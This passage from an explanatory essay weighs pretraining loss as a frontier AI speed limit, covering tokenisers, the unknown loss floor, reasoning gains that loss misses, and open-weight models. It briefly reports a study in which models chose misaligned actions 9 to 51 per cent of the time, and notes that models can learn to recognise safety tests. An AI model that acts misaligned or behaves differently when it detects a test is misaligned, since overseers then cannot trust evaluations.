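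The most obvious difficulty is comparing loss between companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* both point to the differences in tokenisers and training data described earlier. Measuring loss per byte would correct only for the tokenisers. Companies would also need a common test text, but the results would be worthless if they could train on it. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the measurements if the companies trusted it with their models.

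Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.60, the model has eliminated 38 per cent of its avoidable loss, but if the floor is 0.30, only 13 per cent. OpenAI concedes that smaller improvements may bring larger jumps in ability as models approach the floor. Evenly spaced limits could then allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

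Progress after pretraining is a more serious problem, because loss does not measure it. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable despite its higher loss. Developers who reached the limit could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and would have a stronger incentive to do so. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include a second limit based on tests of ability, which would partly address this problem.

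Loss is also a poor measure of whether a model is truthful or safe. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers made this point about accuracy, and the earlier example of "Canberra" and "Sydney" illustrates it. The four models that Tice and colleagues trained probably predicted ordinary text about equally well, yet their rates of misaligned choices ranged from 9 to 51 per cent. O'Shei would prefer limits based on what a model does in isolated tests, including whether it stays within its permissions. Such tests are closer to the harm people want to prevent, but a model can learn to recognise them, and they cannot cover an ability that nobody expects.

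These objections are stronger against using loss as the only limit than against using it to trigger closer inspection. For a trigger, each company could compare new models with its own earlier ones, which avoids most of the problems with tokenisers and data. A binding agreement needs more than these comparisons, and Pachocki has not proposed a first limit or a date. The agreement would also have to include developers of open-weight models, since no one can recall a model once people have downloaded it.
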